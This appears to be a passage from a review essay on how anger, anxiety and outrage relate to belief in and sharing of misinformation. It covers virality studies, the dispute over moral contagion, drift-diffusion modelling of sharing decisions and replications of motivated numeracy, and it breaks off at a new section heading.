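Emotional pictures may affect belief differently from emotional words because loaded words can make the writer seem biased, whereas a photograph of a burning car may look like proof of what happened. That explanation is untested, and the experiments also differed in other ways. In the studies by Phillips and colleagues, participants judged each claim while they could see the emotional wording. Vlasceanu and colleagues removed the pictures before the final ratings, and they speculate that emotional pictures made the statements easier to remember and therefore easier to believe.

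If memory is the reason, emotional words might also increase belief after a delay. *The Immediate and Delayed Beliefs in Headlines With High-arousal Sentence Starters* (2025) examined headlines that began with words such as "Shocking". Readers doubted them more at first, but the doubt faded and they eventually believed the claims, as Petrova reports in *Shocking headlines spark initial doubt but eventually build belief* (2025). This resembles the sleeper effect, in which people remember a message but forget why they distrusted it. Delay may not fully explain the results for pictures, though, because participants in those experiments gave their final ratings in the same session.

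## Emotional content and the spread of posts online

Records from news websites and social media platforms show what people passed on, whereas most experiments record what people say they would share. In a typical study of these records, Phillips and colleagues found that emotionally worded posts on X received more retweets. Such studies measure sharing, so they provide little evidence about belief. Most use counts of emotional words, clicks on reaction buttons, or other people's ratings of how emotional the content is, and few measure what readers felt.

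### Arousal and the most e-mailed articles

In an early study, *What Makes Online Content Viral?*, Berger and Milkman (2011) collected the 6,956 articles that appeared on the *New York Times* home page over three months in 2008 and recorded which ones reached the website's list of most e-mailed articles. A fifth did. Raters judged how much anger, anxiety, sadness or awe each of 2,566 articles evoked. These ratings estimate readers' emotional reactions but don't come from the people who e-mailed the articles.

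An article one standard deviation above average for anger was 34% more likely to make the list, which would raise a 20% chance to about 27%. The increase was 30% for awe and 21% for anxiety, while sadness lowered the chance by 16%. Positive articles did better than negative ones overall, but valence cannot explain why anger and sadness, both negative, had opposite associations with sharing. Berger and Milkman suggest that arousing emotions increase sharing because they make people readier to act.

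The researchers accounted for how long each article spent in prominent places on the home page and how interesting, surprising and useful it was. The results for anger, awe and anxiety also held within topics such as health or sport, but the result for sadness was no longer statistically significant.

In one of their small experiments, 45 people read about an airline whose baggage handlers had damaged a band's guitars. Those who read an infuriating version were much more willing to share it than those who read a milder one (5.71 versus 3.37 on a seven-point scale), and they reported more arousal. However, in the infuriating version the airline also refused to pay for the damage, so readers had a better reason to warn their friends.

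All the articles came from one reputable newspaper, so the study cannot show whether arousal helps false news spread more than it helps true news. E-mailing an article to a relative may also differ from posting it in public.

### Moral-emotional words and retweets

In *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017) studied emotional language in 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. They used two existing word lists, one of moral words and one of emotional words. They called the 159 words on both lists, such as "hate", moral-emotional. Words on only one list were distinctly moral ("duty") or distinctly emotional ("fear").

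The researchers then estimated how the number of retweets changed with each kind of word. In simplified form, their model is:

log(expected retweets) = b₀ + b₁M + b₂E + b₃ME + controls

M, E and ME are the numbers of distinctly moral, distinctly emotional and moral-emotional words in the tweet. The controls include how many followers the author had, whether the account was verified and whether the tweet contained a link, picture or video. The model is a negative binomial regression, which suits counts that vary widely. About 70% or more of the tweets on each topic had no retweets.

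Raising the mathematical constant e to the power b₃ gives the incidence rate ratio, the number by which expected retweets are multiplied for each extra moral-emotional word. A ratio of 1 means no difference. The ratios were 1.19 for gun control, 1.17 for same-sex marriage and 1.24 for climate change, with an average of 1.20. At the average ratio, if the expected number of retweets is 10 for a tweet with no moral-emotional words, it is 12 for a similar tweet with one such word and 14.4 for a similar tweet with two.

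Brady and colleagues named this pattern moral contagion. Whether positive or negative words did better depended on the topic. For same-sex marriage, positive moral-emotional words had a ratio of 1.92 and negative ones 0.87, but for climate change only the negative words predicted more retweets. Sad language predicted fewer retweets on all three topics, which is consistent with Berger and Milkman's theory of arousal. For gun control and climate change, moral-emotional words predicted retweets by people on the poster's own political side more strongly than retweets by opponents.

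The study did not assess whether the tweets were true, so the 20% figure applies to political tweets in general. The finding is relevant to misinformation because someone who invents a story can choose its wording freely.

### The dispute over moral contagion

Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, reproduced these results from the original data, then applied the same method to six other collections of tweets. They also tried a deliberately absurd alternative, counting the letters X, Y and Z in each tweet. The table gives the incidence rate ratios with 95% confidence intervals, without controls for the tweet author's followers and similar factors.

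| Topic | Tweets | Per moral-emotional word | Per X, Y or Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | 172,697 | 1.15 (1.11–1.18) | 1.08 (1.07–1.08) |
| #MeToo | 151,035 | 0.91 (0.88–0.95) | 1.13 (1.12–1.15) |
| Mueller report | 39,068 | 1.28 (1.16–1.42) | 1.12 (1.10–1.14) |
| 2016 US election | 8,233 | 1.02 (0.98–1.06) | 1.01 (1.00–1.03) |
| Brexit result | 5,660 | 0.89 (0.72–1.13) | 1.00 (0.95–1.06) |
| Women's March | 3,778 | 1.01 (0.77–1.38) | 0.89 (0.82–0.96) |

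Moral-emotional words predicted significantly more sharing in two of the six collections and significantly less in one. With the original controls added, the COVID-19 ratio fell to 1.01 and was no longer significant. The three letters predicted significantly more sharing in four collections. Tweet length may partly explain this, since a longer tweet has room for more of any letter or word.

Burton and colleagues also showed that results depend heavily on researchers' choices. A handful of tweets receive most of the retweets, and there is no obvious rule for deciding whether to exclude them as outliers. Researchers also disagree about which controls to use. When Burton and colleagues ran many defensible combinations of these choices on the three largest collections, they got positive, negative or null results for moral-emotional words, depending on the combination.

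The letter test shows that a statistically significant result in a huge collection of tweets is poor evidence of cause and effect. It doesn't show that moral-emotional words have no effect, and some of the six collections were weak tests of that. The election collection included only tweets with more than 1,000 retweets, so it left out nearly all the unsuccessful ones. The interval for the Women's March collection is wide enough to include the original 20% increase.

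The original researchers support their side of the dispute with more data. *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks* (Brady, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered replication with 849,266 messages, which found a ratio of 1.15. It also pools 27 studies from five laboratories, with about 4.8 million messages, and finds an average ratio of 1.12 (95% confidence interval 1.06 to 1.19). *Psychologists observe moral contagion on Facebook & Twitter* (Hendrix, 2021), an article on the team's early results, lists Brett Kavanaugh's Supreme Court confirmation and mask-wearing during the pandemic among the new topics.

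The pooled result from 27 sets of correlations is good evidence that the pattern generalises, though the average is smaller than the 2017 estimate. It is a weaker answer to the letter test, because if moral-emotional tweets tend to differ from others in length, topic or timing, pooling will average those differences in with any effect of the words.

Word lists can also misclassify tweets because they ignore context. *Revisiting Moral Contagion Theory in Social Media Data* (Cheng, Rice and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to judge the moral content of tweets in all nine collections from the two earlier papers. Moral content predicted more retweets in seven of them. But the analysis controlled for moral-emotional words, so these preliminary results are better evidence about moral content than about emotion.

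The effect also varies widely by topic. In *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events*, Li, Wang and Cao (2025) analysed 189,872 posts on Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter. They counted moral-emotional words per 100 characters, which partly accounts for post length. The ratio was 1.34 for incidents involving front-line officials such as police officers, 1.04 for disputes about education policy and 0.84 for gender-based violence. Li and colleagues suggest that moral-emotional words work best when readers can blame an individual. With only three topics, other explanations are possible, including Chinese content moderation.

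Experiments offer better evidence of cause, and Brady and Van Bavel (2025) report that theirs show moral-emotional expression has a causal role in people's intentions to share. So the wording probably makes some political messages more shareable, but the tweets alone cannot show how much of the 12% average is due to it.

### True and false rumours on Twitter

Unlike these word-count studies, *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018) compared true with false messages, using about 126,000 stories that some 3 million people tweeted between 2006 and 2017. A cascade is an original tweet and all its retweets. The most successful 1% of false cascades reached between 1,000 and 100,000 people, while true stories rarely reached more than 1,000. False news was 70% more likely to be retweeted than true news, according to Mother Jones' *Twitter Users Spread Fake News Farther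 and Faster Than the Truth* (2018).

Automated accounts sped up true and false stories equally, so Vosoughi and colleagues attribute the difference in how they spread to human users. They also found that false stories were more novel, and suggest that people like to share new things. Replies to false stories expressed fear, disgust and surprise, while replies to true ones expressed anticipation, sadness, joy and trust.

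The emotional language in replies is only indirect evidence of why people retweeted. The people who reply to a story may not be the ones who share it. Disgust or anger could be aimed at the events in the story or at the person spreading a lie. Surprise is also ambiguous, because "I can't believe this" may mean that the person is surprised by the story or that they think it is false.

The study was also limited to stories that fact-checkers had checked. Fact-checkers have little reason to investigate a false rumour that nobody is sharing, so the false stories they cover are probably more popular than most. And they have no reason to check an earthquake or an election result that every news outlet has reported, so they miss some of the true stories that spread furthest. Both kinds of selection would make false news look more viral than it is. The findings therefore apply to contested stories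 and do not show that false news in general spreads more than true news.

Juul and Ugander (2021), in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, reanalysed Twitter data on true and false news to see whether they spread differently. A story can spread broadly, when many people retweet one popular account, or deeply, when it passes along a chain from person to person. But bigger cascades tend to be both broader and deeper, so false stories might have a distinctive shape merely because their cascades were bigger. Juul and Ugander therefore compared true and false cascades of the same size. According to Stanford University (2021), if a true and a false story had each reached 100 people, nobody could tell from the pattern of sharing which was which.

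False stories in the data still reached more people than true ones. The reanalysis suggests that the two differed mainly in infectiousness, meaning how readily each person who encounters a story passes it on. Small differences in infectiousness can greatly change how widely a story is shared. In a simple model, a story gets an average of 5 shares in total if each share leads on average to 0.8 further shares, and 10 if each leads to 0.9.

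An emotional reaction that made each reader slightly more likely to retweet would fit this pattern well, but so would novelty or an algorithm that showed false stories to more people. The pattern also means that platforms could not identify false news by looking for unusually long chains of sharing.

### Outrage and untrustworthy sources

In *Misinformation exploits outrage to spread online*, McLoughlin, Brady and colleagues (2024) classified links by the quality of the website they led to, rather than relying on fact-checked stories. This allowed them to study 1,063,298 links on Facebook and 44,529 tweets, although a website's quality doesn't always match the accuracy of its individual articles. They defined outrage as a mixture of anger and disgust at a perceived moral wrong, and measured it by counting "angry" reactions on Facebook and using software to detect outrage in replies on Twitter.

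Links to untrustworthy sources drew more outrage on both platforms. In three comparisons on Twitter, the odds that a reply contained outrage were 1.6 to 2.7 times as high for untrustworthy links as for trustworthy ones. This might be because the people who see misinformation are angrier to begin with. The researchers therefore limited one of the three comparisons on each platform to trustworthy and untrustworthy links posted by the same users. The difference was smallest in that comparison but remained, so differences in audience may explain some of it.

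Links and tweets that drew more outrage were also shared more, whether the source was trustworthy or not. On Facebook, the relationship was slightly stronger for untrustworthy sources. On Twitter, it was stronger for untrustworthy sources in two comparisons and for trustworthy ones in the third, which used matched users. Outrage therefore seems to go with sharing in general, with no consistent advantage for misinformation. But if untrustworthy sources provoke more outrage, they will benefit from it more often.

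Sharing can also cause outrage, because a widely shared post reaches more people who might react angrily. The Facebook results held when McLoughlin and colleagues controlled for audience size, so wider reach is less likely to be the whole explanation.

Two experiments used headlines that Snopes had fact-checked and that other people had rated as high or low in outrage. Among 730 participants, the outrageous headlines increased willingness to share by a similar amount for true and false news. Another 745 participants rated accuracy, and outrage did not significantly affect how well they distinguished true headlines from false ones. That estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from −0.38 to 0.68, while the average difference between ratings of true and false headlines was 0.65. The outrageous headlines also reported different events from the milder ones, so the experiments cannot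 fully separate the effect of outrage from that of subject matter.

McLoughlin and colleagues' best-known claim, that people share misinformation that provokes outrage without reading it, comes from their Facebook data, since their experiments did not give participants articles to open. Links with more angry reactions were shared more by people who had not clicked on them. The researchers infer that outrage strengthens motives other than accuracy, such as showing loyalty to a group.

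That inference goes further than the evidence. The researchers counted unread shares but did not report what proportion of shares were unread. A link that people share twice as often will probably have about twice as many unread shares, even if readers are no more careless about it. Other emotional reactions were similarly associated with unread sharing, so the result is not specific to outrage. And someone who shares an article unread may still believe the headline.

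### Anger, fear and untrustworthy news over four years

If emotion drives the spread of misinformation, a surge of public anger might bring more of it. Researchers tested this with about 138 million tweets that some 29,000 Austrian users posted from January 2019 to March 2023. They measured anger and fear in the wording of German-language tweets and identified links to news websites that NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, had scored below 60 out of 100.

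Their model predicted each day's anger, fear and proportion of untrustworthy news from the levels of all three over the previous nine days. Anger and fear together explained less than 5% of the variation in the sharing of untrustworthy news up to two weeks ahead, and that sharing explained equally little of the variation in either emotion. But tweeting rose around major events, and the researchers conclude that these events drive both emotion and misinformation, and that the two don't reinforce each other.

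People whose tweets were angrier on average, or varied more in anger, were more likely to share untrustworthy news at some point. But the emotion they expressed around the time of sharing did not predict it. Sharing misinformation therefore seems to have more to do with differences between people than with passing anger, though people can be angry without tweeting angrily.

The result is compatible with the study of outrage by McLoughlin and colleagues, because that study measured how other people responded to particular links, while the Austrian analysis measured what users expressed across all their tweets. A reader who shares an infuriating link and soon forgets it would barely affect a country's daily average. The Austrian analysis is evidence against the idea that misinformation spreads more when public anger or fear rises, at least on Austrian Twitter.

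### Content, algorithms and heavy sharers

A post's number of shares depends on how many people see it and what proportion of them pass it on. Researchers can usually count the shares, but often don't know how many people saw the post or why it appeared in their feeds. Suppose a calm post gets 100 shares from 10,000 viewers, and an outraged one gets 200. There are at least three explanations for the difference:

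- Outrage doubles the pull of the content, so 2% of 10,000 viewers share it instead of 1%.
- The platform's ranking algorithm shows the outraged post to 20,000 people, and 1% of them share it as before.
- Both posts have 10,000 viewers, but the outraged one reaches 100 people who share almost everything of that kind, while the rest share it at the usual rate of 1%.

These explanations can also work together. Algorithms often promote posts that attract reactions, so a small difference in how people respond could greatly change who sees a post. McLoughlin and colleagues point out that an algorithm might promote an article because users are angry that it is false. William Brady, one of the researchers, blames both algorithms and human psychology in Northwestern University's *Misinformation exploits outrage to spread online, new Northwestern study suggests* (2024). The team hopes to isolate the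 algorithms' contribution in later work, but platforms reveal little about how their algorithms work and have reduced researchers' access to data.

Sharing totals can also mislead, because a few heavy sharers can make their behaviour look typical of people in general. In the Austrian data, 83.5% of users shared some news, but only 14.1% ever shared a link to an untrustworthy source. Some of them may share out of habit, with little feeling about the particular story. Rathje and Van Bavel, in *Psychology of virality*, also note that widely shared content is often not widely liked, which suggests that shares don't reflect what most users want to see.

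Even identifying the most influential users is hard, because someone may see a story through a friend's retweet, a search or a recommendation, and platform data do not reliably record which. Researchers have to accept the data as supplied or guess how the story passed between users. *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics*, a 2024 study of Twitter and Bluesky data, shows that this choice significantly changes which users appear influential.

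To measure how emotional content itself affects sharing, researchers would need to show calm and emotional versions of the same post to randomly chosen users, keep the algorithm from favouring either version, and record every view as well as every share. They could then check whether any difference in sharing remained after leaving out the users who share the most. Few researchers outside the platforms can run such an experiment on a real feed.

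## How anger and anxiety affect the decision to share

Platform records show which posts people shared, but rarely what they felt at the time. To study those feelings, researchers either make people angry or anxious or ask them how they feel. They then measure sharing, nearly always by asking people how willing they would be to share a post.

### Anger and disgust

Jiang, Yu, Guo and Peng tested how anger affects the sharing of misinformation in three experiments in China, published in 2026 as *Moral anger accelerates misinformation sharing*. Dolan describes all three. In the first, 223 people read 24 false headlines about acts ranging from neutral to severely wrong. A label gave each headline's source a credibility rating between 0% and 100%. Before saying how willing they were to share a headline, participants rated its accuracy, the morality of the events, or nothing.

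People were more willing to share headlines from credible sources and headlines about severe wrongs. Severity had the largest effect on participants who had just judged the morality of the wrong. Participants who judged either accuracy or morality relied less on the credibility label. The experiment varied what the headlines said but did not manipulate readers' feelings, so it cannot separate anger from other reasons for sharing news of a serious wrong.

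In the second experiment, which compared anger with disgust, 116 university students read 18 false headlines about minor or severe wrongs, from sources labelled as high or low in credibility. Before deciding whether to share the headlines, one group rated how angry they felt, another rated how disgusted they felt, and a control group gave a neutral rating. The anger group was more willing than the other two to share headlines from low-credibility sources. The disgust group was no more willing to share than the control group.

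Peng proposes that anger moves people to confront a wrong, while disgust makes them keep their distance. If so, research on outrage, a mixture of the two, groups a feeling that promotes sharing with one that does not.

Asking people to rate their anger is a weak way to make them angry. The question may have drawn their attention to anger they already felt, or led them to think anger was the proper response. Because all the headlines were false, the experiment could not measure sharing discernment.

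In the third experiment, the researchers induced anger by having 63 students write about a memory that made them intensely angry. The students then said how willing they were to share 36 true and false headlines with low, ambiguous or high credibility labels. The researchers analysed these decisions with a drift-diffusion model and concluded that anger lowered the amount of evidence people needed before deciding.

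### The drift-diffusion model

The drift-diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff developed, describes how a person chooses between two options by gradually accumulating evidence. The process can be pictured as a marker moving between two boundaries, "share" at the top and "don't share" at the bottom. Reasons for sharing push the marker up, reasons against push it down, and random noise makes it wobble. The person decides when the marker touches a boundary. "Evidence" here means anything that bears on the choice, so a headline may push the marker towards "share" because it seems true or because it would amuse a friend.

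The standard version, as *Duration discrimination* sets it out, has four parameters:

- The drift rate, v, is the average rate at which evidence builds up. It is positive if the evidence favours sharing and negative if it doesn't.
- The boundary separation, a, is the distance between the boundaries. A cautious person has a large a.
- The starting point shows which way the person leans before considering the headline.
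- The non-decision time covers everything else, such as reading the words and pressing the button.

Researchers estimate these parameters from people's choices and response times together. Because of the noise, the marker sometimes reaches the boundary that the evidence does not favour. If it starts halfway between the boundaries and the noise has a standard size of 1, the chance that it reaches the favoured one is:

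P = 1/(1 + e^(−va))

Here v is the size of the drift, regardless of direction. With v = 1, lowering a from 2 to 1.5 cuts the chance from 0.88 to 0.82 and the average decision time, excluding non-decision time, by 37%. Psychologists can produce this trade-off by telling people to emphasise speed over accuracy, as *Motivation by reward jointly improves speed and accuracy* explains.

Lowering the boundary makes choices faster and noisier but does not favour sharing. The table shows this for a headline that a reader usually declines to share (v = −1) and one that the reader usually shares (v = 1).

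| Change | Chance of sharing the usually declined headline | Chance of sharing the usually shared headline |
|---|---|---|
| None (a = 2, unbiased start) | 12% | 88% |
| Boundary separation falls to 1.5 | 18% | 82% |
| Starting point moves to 60% of the way up | 19% | 93% |
| Drift rises by 0.25 | 18% | 92% |

With any of the three changes, the reader is about equally likely to share the headline they would usually decline. For the headline they would usually share, the lower boundary reduces sharing, while the other two changes increase it. The lower boundary also speeds up decisions about both headlines, whereas the other two changes speed up decisions about the usually shared headline and slow down decisions about the usually declined one.

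### Haste and the wish to share

Dolan reports that, in the model from the third experiment, anger lowered the decision threshold but did not change people's ability to distinguish true from false information. Dolan mentions no shift in the starting point and no general pull towards sharing. The model therefore gives more support to the idea that anger makes people hasty than to the idea that it makes them want to share.

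Haste alone could still spread false news. People decline to share most false headlines, and a lower boundary moves every choice closer to fifty-fifty, so they would share more of them. This may be why anger increased sharing from low-credibility sources in the second experiment. If haste were anger's only effect, angry people would also pass over some headlines they would normally share, such as important news from a trusted outlet. If anger increased sharing of those too, it would have to affect sharing in some other way as well.

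People can become less discerning in what they share even when their ability to tell true from false is unchanged. In the model, that unchanged ability most naturally means that true and false headlines still differed as much in drift. Suppose the usually shared headline in the table is true and the usually declined one is false. Lowering the boundary then shrinks the gap in sharing from 76 to 64 points, although the reader grasps the evidence as well as before. Hurried readers in the time-pressure experiment showed a similar loss of accuracy in what they believed.

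A lower boundary would matter more if people already leaned towards sharing false news. Alvarez-Zuzek, Grujic and Gallotti (2024), in *Drift Diffusion Model to understand (mis)information sharing dynamic in complex networks*, fitted the model to existing data on online sharing. They concluded that people have a stronger instinctive inclination to share misleading news, and that thinking curbs it, especially in cautious people. If that inclination means people start 60% of the way from declining to sharing, lowering the boundary from 2 to 1.5 raises the chance of sharing the usually declined headline from 19% to 26%. Anger could then increase sharing by giving people less time to overcome that inclination.

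That combination is speculative, because Alvarez-Zuzek and colleagues did not study anger and Jiang and colleagues had only 63 participants in the experiment that used the model. As Dolan describes it, that experiment also induced only anger, so fear or excitement might lower the threshold just as much.

### Anxiety and willingness to share

There is much more research on anxiety, but most of it is weaker evidence that the emotion causes sharing. Sun and Xie (2026), in *Do Heuristic Cues Affect Misinformation Sharing?*, pooled 31 studies of five cues that might affect whether people share misinformation. Of the five, anxiety had the strongest correlation with sharing, at .34. If both measures follow a normal distribution, about 61% of people with above-average anxiety would also be above average in sharing misinformation, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

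The correlation was .25 for misinformation that fitted people's existing views, .13 for endorsement by others and −.12 for fact-checking labels. The authority of the source had no clear effect. These figures may not be comparable. An experimenter can easily add a label or a count of likes to a post, but studies of anxiety often ask people to report both how anxious they are and what they would share. Two answers from the same person tend to correlate more strongly, partly because some people choose high numbers for everything. The 31 studies also cover all five cues, so the estimate for anxiety probably rests on far fewer of them.

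Sun and Xie write that anxiety makes people more likely to share misinformation, but a correlation cannot establish this. Many researchers assume a causal order in their statistical models. *Perceived Information Overload and Unverified Information Sharing on WeChat*, for example, uses a mediation model in which too much information about COVID-19 makes people anxious and anxiety then affects sharing. If people report all of these things in one questionnaire, such a model can show that their answers fit that order, but the answers may fit another order equally well.

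Even a randomised experiment may produce mostly correlational evidence. In *Believing and sharing misinformation, fact-checks, and accurate information on social media*, Freiling, Krause and colleagues (2023) asked 719 Americans to write for two minutes about a situation that had made them extremely anxious or relaxed. Participants then saw six Facebook posts about COVID-19: two false, two accurate and two fact-checks. The writing task worked, with anxiety averaging 3.46 on a seven-point scale in the anxious group and 2.55 in the relaxed group.

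The researchers then related belief and sharing to how anxious people said they were, instead of comparing the two groups. Their test of the writing task suggests that group membership explained only about 6% of the variation in reported anxiety. Most of the rest presumably reflected differences among the participants themselves, who answered the survey in the first months of the pandemic. The results are therefore better evidence about anxious people than about the effect of making somebody anxious.

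More anxious participants were more willing to share false posts (standardised coefficient .46), fact-checks (.43) and accurate posts (.42). In raw terms, each extra point of anxiety went with a rise in willingness to share of roughly 0.45 points for false posts and 0.41 for accurate ones, so sharing discernment hardly changed. It also went with a rise in belief of about 0.28 points for false posts but only 0.12 for accurate ones, which suggests somewhat worse truth discernment. As Freiling and colleagues point out, the study would have seemed to show that anxiety specifically promotes misinformation if it had included only false posts.

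Sharing may also cause anxiety. *Examining the impact of sharing COVID-19 misinformation online on mental health* compared users who were similar in many ways, including their prior anxiety. Those who shared misinformation became more anxious afterwards. The researchers suspect a vicious circle in which anxious people share false claims and become more anxious as a result. Matching users this way cannot rule out an event that both alarmed some of them and prompted them to share, but the finding is a reason not to assume that the pooled correlation reflects only the effect of anxiety on sharing.

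In *The temporal nature of emotions and misinformation*, the four-year Austrian study of Twitter posts, fear was linked less strongly and less consistently than anger to sharing untrustworthy news. Users whose anger lasted longer were less likely to share such news, so volatile anger seems to matter more than lasting anger. However, the study may understate the role of anxiety if worried people express their feelings in tweets less than angry people do.

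### Fear and effort

Fearful people may say they would share a message and then put less work into passing it on. *When Fear Backfires* (Cheung-Blunden and Zhou, 2025) reported on two samples of Canadian adults. In the first study, 593 people read ten tweets, either about everyday life or about illegal border crossings and terrorist attacks. They said how many they would share, summarised the tweets in their own words, and then rated their fear. The researchers recorded how much they wrote and how long they spent writing.

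The more afraid people were, the more tweets they wanted to share, even when the tweets were about everyday life. One of those tweets was about the seasons in other parts of the world, which nobody would share as a warning. As in the study by Freiling and colleagues, fear seems to have been associated with a general readiness to share, or perhaps with a habit of giving high answers.

Fearful people also wrote shorter summaries of the threatening tweets and finished them sooner. A second study, of 577 people, found the same pattern with tweets about COVID-19 and its vaccines. Cheung-Blunden and Zhou explain this by the function of fear, which is to make people avoid a threat. Carelessness could also produce short, quick summaries, but in the first study fear was not linked to shorter or quicker summaries of the neutral tweets. This favours avoidance only slightly, because the difference between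 the two sets of tweets barely reached statistical significance (p = .049 for length and .041 for time).

Emotionality reduced the effort people put into a summary, but nobody in either study actually shared anything, despite the claim in the paper's subtitle that emotionality reduces online sharing. Effort on a summary may be a fair stand-in for retelling a story in one's own words, but it is a poor one for pressing a repost button. The researchers accept that the gap between intention and behaviour may be smaller where sharing takes a single click.

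The experimenters did not control fear either. In the first study, the threatening tweets did not make people more afraid than the neutral ones did, so the differences in fear probably came from something else. The researchers told participants that the tweets came from well-established sources, and did not compare true tweets with false ones. The studies therefore do not show whether fear makes people share less misinformation.

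### Warning, condemning and asking

People sometimes share out of habit or without paying attention, but an anxious or angry person may also have a reason to share a claim they are unsure of. Someone who reads that a local brand of baby milk is contaminated may doubt the report but still forward it to friends with babies, because it could protect a child if true and would cause some needless worry if false. Let B be the benefit of sharing a true warning and H the harm of sharing a false one, as the sender judges them. The sender will consider sharing worthwhile if they think the probability that the report is true exceeds H/(B + H). If the benefit seems nine times as large as the harm, any probability above 10% is enough. Anxiety could lower that threshold by making the danger seem worse, without changing how likely the person thinks it is.

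Some anxious people want to know whether a claim is true. *An Examination of Factors Contributing to the Acceptance of Online Health Misinformation* describes them as looking for information that either justifies or eases their worry. One way to look for it is to post the claim and ask, "Has anyone else heard this?" A researcher counting shares would record that post just like an endorsement, and friends may pass the claim on without the question. The same paper cites a finding that anxious people spread misinformation to vent their feelings, in which case they may give little thought to accuracy.

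Angry people more often have a target, and *Assessing Mechanisms Underlying the Sharing of Official and Unofficial Information* draws on earlier research to argue that they share damaging information to discredit or punish that target. It therefore predicts that people angry at their government's handling of the pandemic will share unofficial but not official information. McLoughlin and colleagues suggest that angry people may also share news to take a moral stand.

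People may also be angry at the claim itself. In *When Good People Make Fake News Go Viral*, an experiment with 184 people, fake news about climate change provoked more anger than real news, especially when rude comments followed it. That anger was related to intentions to share. Some of these readers may have wanted to share the story because they believed it, and others because they wanted to expose it.

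The emotion that leads people to share also depends on what they already think. The review *Distractions, analytical thinking and falling for fake news* describes research by Ali and colleagues in which fear tended to make vaccine sceptics share false claims against vaccines, while anger tended to have that effect on people with no firm view. Sceptics may have wanted to warn others of a danger, while undecided people may have needed somebody to blame before they would share the claims.

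Thinking about morality can make people more or less willing to share news. People sometimes spread misinformation they know to be false, but *Moral deliberation reduces people's intentions to share headlines* (2026) finds that they become less willing to share when they think carefully about the ethics of doing so. In the first experiment by Jiang and colleagues, thinking about morality made people more willing to share news of severe wrongs. The results probably differ because participants were judging different things. Jiang and colleagues asked about the behaviour of the people in the story, which gives readers grounds to condemn them, whereas the other study asked readers to consider their own behaviour.

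## Partisan identity and motivated reasoning

Anger at a political opponent gives people a reason to share damaging news about that opponent, and perhaps also to believe it. According to the motivated reasoning account, people use their reasoning to defend conclusions that suit their identity or party. A Democrat who reads that a Republican governor took bribes looks for reasons to accept the report, while a Republican looks for reasons to reject it. *Ideologically biased evaluation of evidence* calls the first habit confirmation bias and the second disconfirmation bias.

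The account combines three claims that need different kinds of evidence:

- People believe concordant headlines more than discordant ones.
- They do so partly because they want those headlines to be true, or gain something by believing them.
- People who reason well are more biased than people who reason badly, because they are better at finding arguments for what they want to believe.

Hardly anyone disputes that people are more likely to believe headlines that fit their politics. But *Understanding belief in political statements using a model-driven experimental approach* notes that it is unclear whether motivation causes this gap or whether people are making good use of what they already know. The most surprising claim about motivated reasoning is that good reasoners are more prone to it. This contradicts the rival reflective reasoning account, which attributes belief in misinformation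 to a lack of thought. The claim could be wrong even if wishful thinking is common.

### Motivated numeracy

The best-known evidence that good reasoners are more biased comes from Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*. They argue that an ordinary citizen who is wrong about climate change has almost no effect on the climate, but one who disagrees with friends and colleagues about it may lose their trust. Believing what the group believes can therefore benefit each person even if it is disastrous for the country. They expect this only on the few factual questions that have become symbols of group loyalty. In the Cultural Cognition Project's *Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm*, Kahan explains that political outlook is a stand-in for those groups, since few people define themselves by ideology.

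In the experiment, 1,111 American adults took a test of numeracy, the ability and inclination to reason with numbers. Each then interpreted the results of one fictional study. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* gives the figures for a version about gun control. Participants did not see the percentages in the last column.

| | Crime increased | Crime decreased | Share with an increase |
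|---|---|---|---|
| Cities with gun control | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Cities without gun control | 107 | 21 | 84% |

Crime rose in a smaller share of the cities with gun control than of those without it, so these data support the conclusion that gun control reduces crime. Readers may conclude the opposite because the number 223 is much larger than the others. Other participants saw the same numbers with the column headings swapped, which reversed the right answer, or presented as the results of a skin cream trial.

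Kahan and colleagues gave participants a numerical problem that 59% got wrong. When it was about skin cream, more numerate people did better and politics made no difference. When it was about a ban on concealed handguns, numeracy helped mainly if the right answer suited the participant's politics. The researchers' explanation is that people accept the tempting wrong answer if they like it and look harder if they don't, and the numerate people who look harder then find the right answer.

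People were more likely to find the right answer when it supported their politics than when it contradicted them. The gap was 45 percentage points among people who had answered seven numeracy questions correctly, and 25 points among those who had answered only three correctly. The evidence that numerate people were more biased is this 20-point difference, which had a margin of error of 16 points either way.

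The experiment did not measure emotion or belief in news. Participants said what a table of data showed, not whether they thought gun bans reduce crime.

### Later tests of motivated numeracy

An Australian study of 504 adults found a similar effect with climate change, but most other attempts to repeat the result have failed. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, count one successful replication by an independent team, six failures and three mixed results. Among the failures, Connor, Sullivan and colleagues, in *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, studied 746 participants and found that the more numerate were no more polarized than the rest. *Interpreting politically-charged numerical information* found partisan bias that did not depend on numerical skill.

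Kahan has argued that small samples of easily recruited volunteers may miss the effect. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2017), a guest post on Kahan's website, also questions whether one of the early failures to find the effect was a convincing replication.

Stagnaro and colleagues designed their study to address the objection about samples. They recruited 2,355 people from a panel that represents the US population, after one of the original researchers confirmed the panel was suitable. Each participant interpreted a table with the original numbers, on one of five subjects: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes.

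Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the right answer suited their politics. More numerate participants also did better, but numeracy helped equally whether or not the right answer suited their politics. On gun control, the topic of the original study, the partisan gap was about 19 points among the less numerate half of participants and about 2 among the more numerate half. The difference between these gaps was not statistically significant, but its direction was the opposite of the original finding.

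*Motivated reasoning about climate change* also links higher numeracy to less bias overall, and finds that numeracy did not change how strongly people's attitudes biased their judgements in the direction they favoured. The idea that skilled reasoners are especially biased therefore has little support, at least for reasoning about numbers, while the partisan gap itself has much stronger support.

### Accuracy and belonging

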